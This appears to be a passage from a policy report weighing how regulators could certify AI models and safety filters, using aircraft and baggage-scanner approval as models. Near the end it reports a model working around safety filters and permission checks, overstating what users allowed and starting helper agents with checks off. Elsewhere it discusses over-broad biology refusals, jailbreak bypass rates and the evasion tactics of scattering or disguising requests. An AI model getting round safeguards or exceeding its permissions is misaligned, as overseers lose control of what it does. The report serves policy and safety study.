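Three million clean trials would support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, but a popular model would need far more trials. If customers give it 100 million tasks a day, one failure in a million means 100 failures a day. To show that severe failures happen less than once a year, testers would need about 110 billion clean trials, or three years of normal use. A less popular model would need fewer trials, but they would still amount to three years of its use, and its developer would probably have replaced it by then.

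Aircraft engineers get around this problem by combining parts that fail independently, and an AI developer could try the same. About 300 trials without a failure would show that a filter misses fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, and another 300 would show that the model itself answers fewer than 1% of them. If the two fail independently, fewer than one request in 10,000 gets through. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 trials. But wording that gets past the filter may well get past the model too, especially if the same company trained both on similar examples. The laboratory would have to test them together to find out whether their failures are independent.

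A laboratory could honestly certify that a model fails fewer than one in 10,000 tests of a stated kind, but tests alone could not show that a model with millions of users will never help cause a catastrophe.

### A design based on aircraft approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for approving frontier models, based mainly on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs. A developer would need permission from a new federal regulator before training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer would have to describe the model, predict its abilities at several points during training, and show that its safety measures and data centres were good enough. If the model turned out far more capable than predicted, the regulator could pause the training.

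While the model trained, the regulator would write a certification basis, as for an aircraft, and the developer would plan how to show that the model meets each requirement. The developer would then run the tests. The regulator would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the tests without saying in advance which ones, and perhaps add private tests. Planning during the months of training would save time that an aircraft manufacturer or a drug company would spend waiting.

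A model that passed would get a deployment card, much like the sample entry, stating where and how the developer could offer it. The requirements would depend on the planned use, so a model for a developer's own staff might face different tests from a public chatbot. After release, the regulator would inspect the developer, collect incident reports and run new tests as people found ways to get more out of the model. It could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

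*Certified Safe* identifies five difficulties that would need much more work:

- A developer could secretly use an uncertified model inside the company, or put one in place of the certified model.
- Regulators may be unable to write a complete list of requirements, because they don't understand many of the risks.
- Developers may be unable to show convincingly that a model meets each requirement.
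- A threshold based on computing power becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve.
- Delays could cost the United States its lead in AI.

It has partial answers to several of them. The FAA added 32 special conditions to its usual rules for the Airbus A380, and an AI regulator could likewise begin with broad principles and add precise rules as it learned. Developers would need approval for each new model, so one that lost the regulator's trust by cheating could quickly fall behind. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since an employee was the first to tell regulators about Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

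The answer about cheating is more convincing than the one about missing requirements. The FAA can write a special condition when engineers know that a feature is new, but a model's new abilities can surprise even its developer. The 737 MAX is also an awkward precedent, because the FAA used the same process to approve a system whose danger it had not understood.

Supporters of approval before release still have a good argument about incentives. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and under a voluntary review they lose nothing if the available tests are too weak to prove much. If they couldn't sell a model until they had shown it was safe, they would have a strong commercial reason to invent better tests.

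### Which models would need a listing

A law requiring approval would have to say which models it covered. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, partly because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. No known model had reached it in August 2024, but the plan is based on the assumption that the most dangerous future models would.

That assumption has not held up well. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed this to better algorithms and called computing power an insufficient guide to what a model can do. The operation count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*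 (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still exceed the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most."

Measuring only pretraining, the first stage of training, would be no better. In this stage a model learns to predict text, and developers track its progress by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The tests behind these scores used different settings, so the smaller gaps may mean little.

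IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. He expected this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. But lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 27 months.

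The law could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. They also doubt that anyone can yet define the abilities clearly enough for a law.

A purchasing list largely avoids this question, because an agency can require a listed model for a particular job however much computing went into training it. But the list would miss models that nobody wants to sell to agencies, including some of the most dangerous ones, so it couldn't replace a law on frontier development.

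### Four models in seven weeks

*Certified Safe* assumed that a developer would release a new generation of models every one to two years. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis, a pace of about 30 a year. A team that took 30 days to test each model would finish 12 a year, so its backlog would grow by 18 a year. Three teams could keep up, but each model would still reach customers a month late, and by then the developer would have two newer ones ready to test. TSA took more than four years to qualify the Smiths cargo scanner. At Google's autumn pace, a developer would release about 130 models in that time.

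Those seven weeks may have been unusually busy, and models built on the same base could share some test results. A hospital also doesn't need every new model and might prefer a well-tested one that is six months old, as long as it can still get repairs.

Computers can run many of the tests quickly. Suppose an approved agent takes an unauthorised action in 0.1% of tasks, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting a new version that does so twice as often. They would need to give each version about 23,500 tasks. If each task takes an hour and 1,000 copies work at once, testing each version takes about a day. Trials with human novices would take much longer, and officials would still have to interpret the results.

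The delay therefore depends mostly on which changes need the slow tests. The scanner, encryption and medical-device schemes suggest three possible rules. A regulator could apply them to new system instructions, to a fine-tune (extra training that adjusts an existing model) or to a new base model:

| Change | Retest every version | Grade each change by its effect | Approve a plan in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
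| New system instructions | Too slow if the developer edits them every week | Works if quick tests decide the grade | Works for routine edits |
| Fine-tune | Thorough, but delays repairs | Hard to grade without running most of the tests | Works for a narrow aim, with limits on side effects |
| New base model | Necessary | Always gets the top grade, so saves no time | Fails, because nobody can list its new abilities |

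The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A one-line instruction to proceed without asking permission could affect an agent more than three pages about tone. A plan for system instructions could therefore allow changes to product names and style, with a short test each time, but send any change to the agent's permissions back to the laboratory.

Fine-tuning is harder to plan for because of its side effects. *Certified Safe* would have developers repeat a large, representative sample of tests after any fine-tuning during the approval process. Once a model was on sale, developers could fine-tune it to fix a threat after only notifying the regulator, and could retest it while customers kept using it. This exception makes sense for urgent repairs, but a developer could abuse it by calling an ordinary upgrade a repair.

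It seems best to combine an advance plan for system instructions and narrow fine-tunes with the full process for each new base model. This would still depend on quick tests to detect problems. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, a quick retest could pass the version that most needed a full test. The expiry date in the sample entry offers some protection, because it would require a full test every six months even if the quick tests had found nothing.

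### Approving the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating the company. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. The developer might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and report separately any decision likely to increase those abilities substantially. Such a law would not need to define when an altered model becomes a new one.

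Their approach also covers dangers that a test of one model would miss. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method. It might also own two models that are fairly safe separately but dangerous when used together, such as a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. A laboratory testing each model separately could reasonably list both.

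They compare AI with banking, where a failure inside the company can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast both with medicines, which normally don't become more dangerous after they leave the factory. The comparison with banking fits a model that runs on its developer's servers. A downloadable model is more like a medicine, because the developer can't change the copies that people already have. Testing before release therefore matters more for downloadable models, and supervising the company afterwards matters less.

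Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies once the necessary abilities have spread, and say they don't have a very good answer to this. The $1 billion threshold would also miss a small company that downloaded a powerful model and removed its safeguards.

They make a good case that a law on frontier development should start with the company. But rules for companies would work better alongside a list than in place of one, because a hospital would still need to know whether anyone had tested the configuration it wants to buy.

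### Taking a model off the list

If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A regulator could delist a model more gradually, by first barring new customers or switching off a risky tool, then setting a date for existing customers to leave. It could also move customers back to the previous listed version, if that version doesn't have the same fault. This works only if the developer still runs the old version, so the regulator could make that a condition of listing. Keeping old models available costs money, but it would make a suspension much less disruptive.

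Delisting a downloadable model wouldn't disable existing copies, and criminals would ignore an approved list as readily as a list of banned models. But an approved list would deal better with altered copies. Changing a single number in the weights gives a model a new fingerprint, so an altered copy of a banned model would escape the ban but still wouldn't be approved.

A downloadable model shouldn't qualify for the list because of filters that a user can delete. *Certified Safe* recommends testing models with the methods that people will have after release, which for a downloadable model can include fine-tuning. A laboratory would try to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, then test the resulting model. A model that became dangerous after fine-tuning might still be suitable as a hosted service.

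A business that uses a hosted model might lose its service the same day, as Anthropic's customers did. One that runs its own copy could keep using it, but might not hear about the delisting unless someone had recorded who downloaded the model.

If most hospitals relied on the same model, a regulator might hesitate to suspend it, just as TSA may have hesitated to suspend the Smiths cargo scanner. The regulator could reduce this risk by listing at least two models from different developers for each important use, and by requiring businesses to test their second choice before they need it.

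## Could safety components be put on such a list?

A list of safety components would be less ambitious than a list of whole models. It could cover filters that block dangerous requests or answers, detectors of AI-generated images and audio, and mechanisms that limit an agent's actions or stop it. Filters have the most published results and the most in common with bomb detectors.

### How a filter works

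Most filters are themselves AI models, smaller than the one they protect. A filter reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and scores how likely they are to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service refuses to answer or sends the request to a weaker model. As with a scanner, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more threats.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early pair of filters from Anthropic. The company wrote rules about what to allow and block, used them to generate artificial training examples, and trained the filters on those examples. One filter checked requests, and the other checked answers as the model wrote them.

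So a filter has a defined target, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and a laboratory could test it with hidden prompts, as MLCommons tests chatbots. But the filter's target is more likely to change than an explosives detector's. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Searching for flaws in software counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find the same flaws, and as low-risk if they could. A request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model. A listing would have to name the edition of the rules as well as the version of the filter.

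### What the published tests found

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, 86% of attacks succeeded against an unfiltered model and 4.4% against a filtered one. Adding the filters increased computing power use by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that neither filter detected it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, which checks each answer together with the request. To save computing power, a simple "probe" first checks the main model's internal activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system then uses both scores to decide whether to refuse.

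The researchers tested the old design, two intermediate ones and the final system. They counted a bypass as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
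| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computing power, as the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run a model. The drop in wrongful refusals is less certain. Anthropic calculates an 87% drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but the table lists the old design's rate as 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

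The evidence on security is also weaker than it looks. Even if the final system were no better than the old design, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model. But testers in Anthropic's bounty programme also failed to get full answers to all eight from the third design in the table, and experts outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks (methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field) for that design.

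Independent comparisons of other filters have had mixed results. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters can often block known attacks, especially those not designed to evade a filter, but that some also block many harmless requests. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that even leading ones did badly when attackers wrote their requests in code. On these requests, two of the leading filters had F1 scores of 35% and 30% when judging the model's final answers. The F1 score combines missed threats and false alarms, and a perfect filter would score 100%.

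*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against the same attacks, which succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A filter model cut this to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. A company using all seven could truthfully advertise seven layers of protection, even though one provided nearly all of it. The study also shows how a tester could underestimate the attacks. The AI model used as a judge refused to grade 240 of about 8,000 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those as failed attacks would have made the attacks look 7 to 9 percentage points less successful.

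### A billion requests a day

Suppose a service gets a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but it means that the filter blocks a million harmless requests a day. An invented filter with three settings shows what a listing authority would have to weigh:

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Detection rate | Dangerous requests missed |
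|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.01% | 100,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Middle | 0.1% | 1 million | 95% | 50 |
| Strict | 1% | 10 million | 99% | 10 |

Moving from lenient to middle catches 150 more dangerous requests and blocks 900,000 more harmless ones, or 6,000 for each extra catch. Moving from middle to strict blocks 225,000 more harmless requests for each extra catch. If a wrongful refusal wastes a minute of someone's time, this second move uses up about two years of one person's work to stop one dangerous request. This could be worthwhile for biological weapons, where a single success might kill thousands, but hardly for a request to deface a website. The authority would therefore need a separate standard for each kind of harm.

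People couldn't check all the alarms. At the middle setting, only about one in 1,050 is real, and spending a minute on each would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days.

An authority could fix the false-alarm rate and then compare how many threats each filter misses at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues did this by setting their filters to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. But even when the overall rate is low, a filter can refuse one group of users often. If chemists send 0.25% of all requests and receive half the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks 10% of their harmless requests.

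Claude Fable 5 shows how strict a developer may make its filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. When *Claude's Benchmark Problems* counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56%. In practice, the service usually passed a blocked request to an older model, so a false alarm didn't usually leave the user without an answer. Across all subjects, requests were passed on in under 5% of sessions, counting both correct blocks and false alarms (The Hacker News, 2026).

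In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter, which cut these diversions by about 85%. It said it had checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no rate for missed threats before or after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from a better filter and how much from a more lenient one. A listing authority should require the rates of both diversions and missed threats after every update.

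### Attackers who can try again

An attacker can test a public filter thousands of times from home. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those its biology filter blocks, but the charge is small. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that rate, 10,000 refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80.

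A downloadable filter is easier still to attack, because someone with a copy can test it in private.

Test results therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the filter. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's 2026 system, which is a lot for a laboratory, but a hundred attackers could put in the same hours in a little over two working days. The attackers' skill also matters more than the time they spend. According to The Hacker News, a bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

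The American government's action against Fable 5 in June began with a reported bypass of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extremely strong.

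The repair took less than three weeks, far less time than for any scanner or encryption module in this comparison. But a 99% block rate for one known method is little evidence of how often the next method would be blocked.

People also disagree about what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed one soon after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was real. A listing authority would have to define failure before any such dispute arose, or every suspension would be contested.

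### The same filter beside another model

ECAC approves a scanner only for use with named trays, and an AI filter may need to be matched even more closely to the model it is used with. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can't simply be moved to another model. A filter that reads only text can be used with other models, but its test results may not hold for them.

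One reason is that disguising a request also makes the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Some of the protection therefore comes from the model's poorer answers to disguised requests. A more capable model might answer them better, and the same filter would then protect less.

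A filter's false-alarm rate can also depend on where it is placed in the system. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), the filter Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7% of a robot's safe tasks when it checked them at the perception stage and on 18.4% at the planning stage. A listing that gave only the filter's name and version would not show this difference.

Some safeguards can't be separated from the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 judge each of its own conversations for misuse straight after replying. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent. The stronger filter also makes mistakes, so these aren't true detection rates. The method can't stop an answer the user has already received,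 though Anthropic says it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

Testing every pairing of a filter with a model would be expensive. Five filters and ten models make 50 pairings, and if each needed 1,700 hours of attacks, testing them all would take one person about 50 years. The laboratory could test only the pairings that somebody wants to sell. When a developer updates a model, the laboratory could rerun old attacks by computer and have human testers work on new ones.

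### A filter that nobody switched on

A certificate for a filter doesn't show that the filter is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested and rated its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

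Anthropic later had another model search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 of them came from the company's own teams or deliberate testing. The public account doesn't show that anyone made progress towards a weapon.

The filter could have passed every laboratory test during those eleven months. Covert tests from ordinary customer accounts would have missed the gap as well, because it affected only contractors. An inspector would need to send test requests through every route to the model, including those for staff and suppliers.

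### Media detectors and stop mechanisms

A laboratory could test detectors of AI-generated media on files their developers have not seen, much as NIST tests face recognition. The results would become outdated whenever somebody released a new image generator. Some detectors look for a hidden mark that a particular generator adds, so their entries on the list would also have to name that generator.

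False alarms do a different kind of harm here because they discredit genuine evidence. Suppose 1% of the pictures sent to a newspaper are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of real photographs. Only about one alarm in six would be correct. Such a detector might be good enough to help an editor choose which pictures to examine, but not which ones to reject.

Permission and stop mechanisms are often ordinary software, so engineers can inspect the code as well as test it. A standard for a stop button could require every copy of an agent, and every program it has started, to halt within five seconds without leaving a payment half-finished. A standard for permissions could require that an agent without email access can never send an email.

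Safety components are harder to test than baggage scanners because an agent, unlike a bag, may look for a way round them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In a few very rare cases it started helper agents with the permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. The laboratory would therefore have to test these components with a capable agent whose task is easier if it breaks the rules, and repeat the test when a more capable agent comes out.

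### What a listing scheme could require

Most of the necessary measures already exist somewhere, though not together:

| Measure | Existing example | What a listing authority could add |
|---|---|---|
| Paired listing | ECAC names the trays for each scanner, and Anthropic tests each model with its own filters | Outside tests of each pair of filter and model |
| Short validity | Temporary encryption certificates last two years | Expiry after three months, or when the model changes |
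| Continuous attacks | Anthropic runs bounties and works with government testers | A minimum effort each month, and published results |
| Fault reporting | Anthropic accepts reports through the HackerOne website and has promised to tell the government about significant ones | A legal duty to report, with deadlines |

Anthropic has given American and British government testers direct access to its filters' scores. These testers can see whether a small change to a request brought it closer to getting through, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether it got through. Official testers need this sort of advantage to find weaknesses before attackers do. The arrangements are voluntary, so Anthropic could end them, but they show that close cooperation is practical.

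Three months is a guess, but a two-year certificate would clearly be too long. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The authority could let a developer install an urgent repair immediately, as long as a laboratory measured both error rates within a few days.

The list would also need a rule for deciding which faults justify a suspension. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale with several other companies. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

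That is reasonable for a single fault, since blocking one model achieves little if ten others give the same help. But it creates a loophole across the industry, because every developer can excuse its own failures by pointing to everyone else's. The authority should assign the score instead of the developer.

A published scale would also have helped in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department how it distinguished between advanced models and how other developers could tell whether they would face the same restrictions.

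### What the list would leave out

A filter's listing would cover only the harms in its standard. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity filters don't cover most fraud. Vetted organisations can also apply for Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with some of the filters relaxed. Even with a list, developers and users could choose not to install a filter unless a law required one.

The largest gap is harm that starts with the model rather than the user. Misuse filters are designed to detect requests for dangerous help, so they don't catch a model inventing a laboratory result in response to an ordinary question. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said it expected Fable to be about as prone to deception and other misaligned behaviour as Mythos, despite Fable's stronger filters, because the two share one underlying model.

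Permission mechanisms help more, because they limit the damage whatever the cause. But they can't stop harm that an agent does within its permissions. An agent that orders medicines for a hospital must be able to place orders, and no permission check will detect that it has ordered the wrong dose. Someone has to test the model itself on that job to find out how often that happens.
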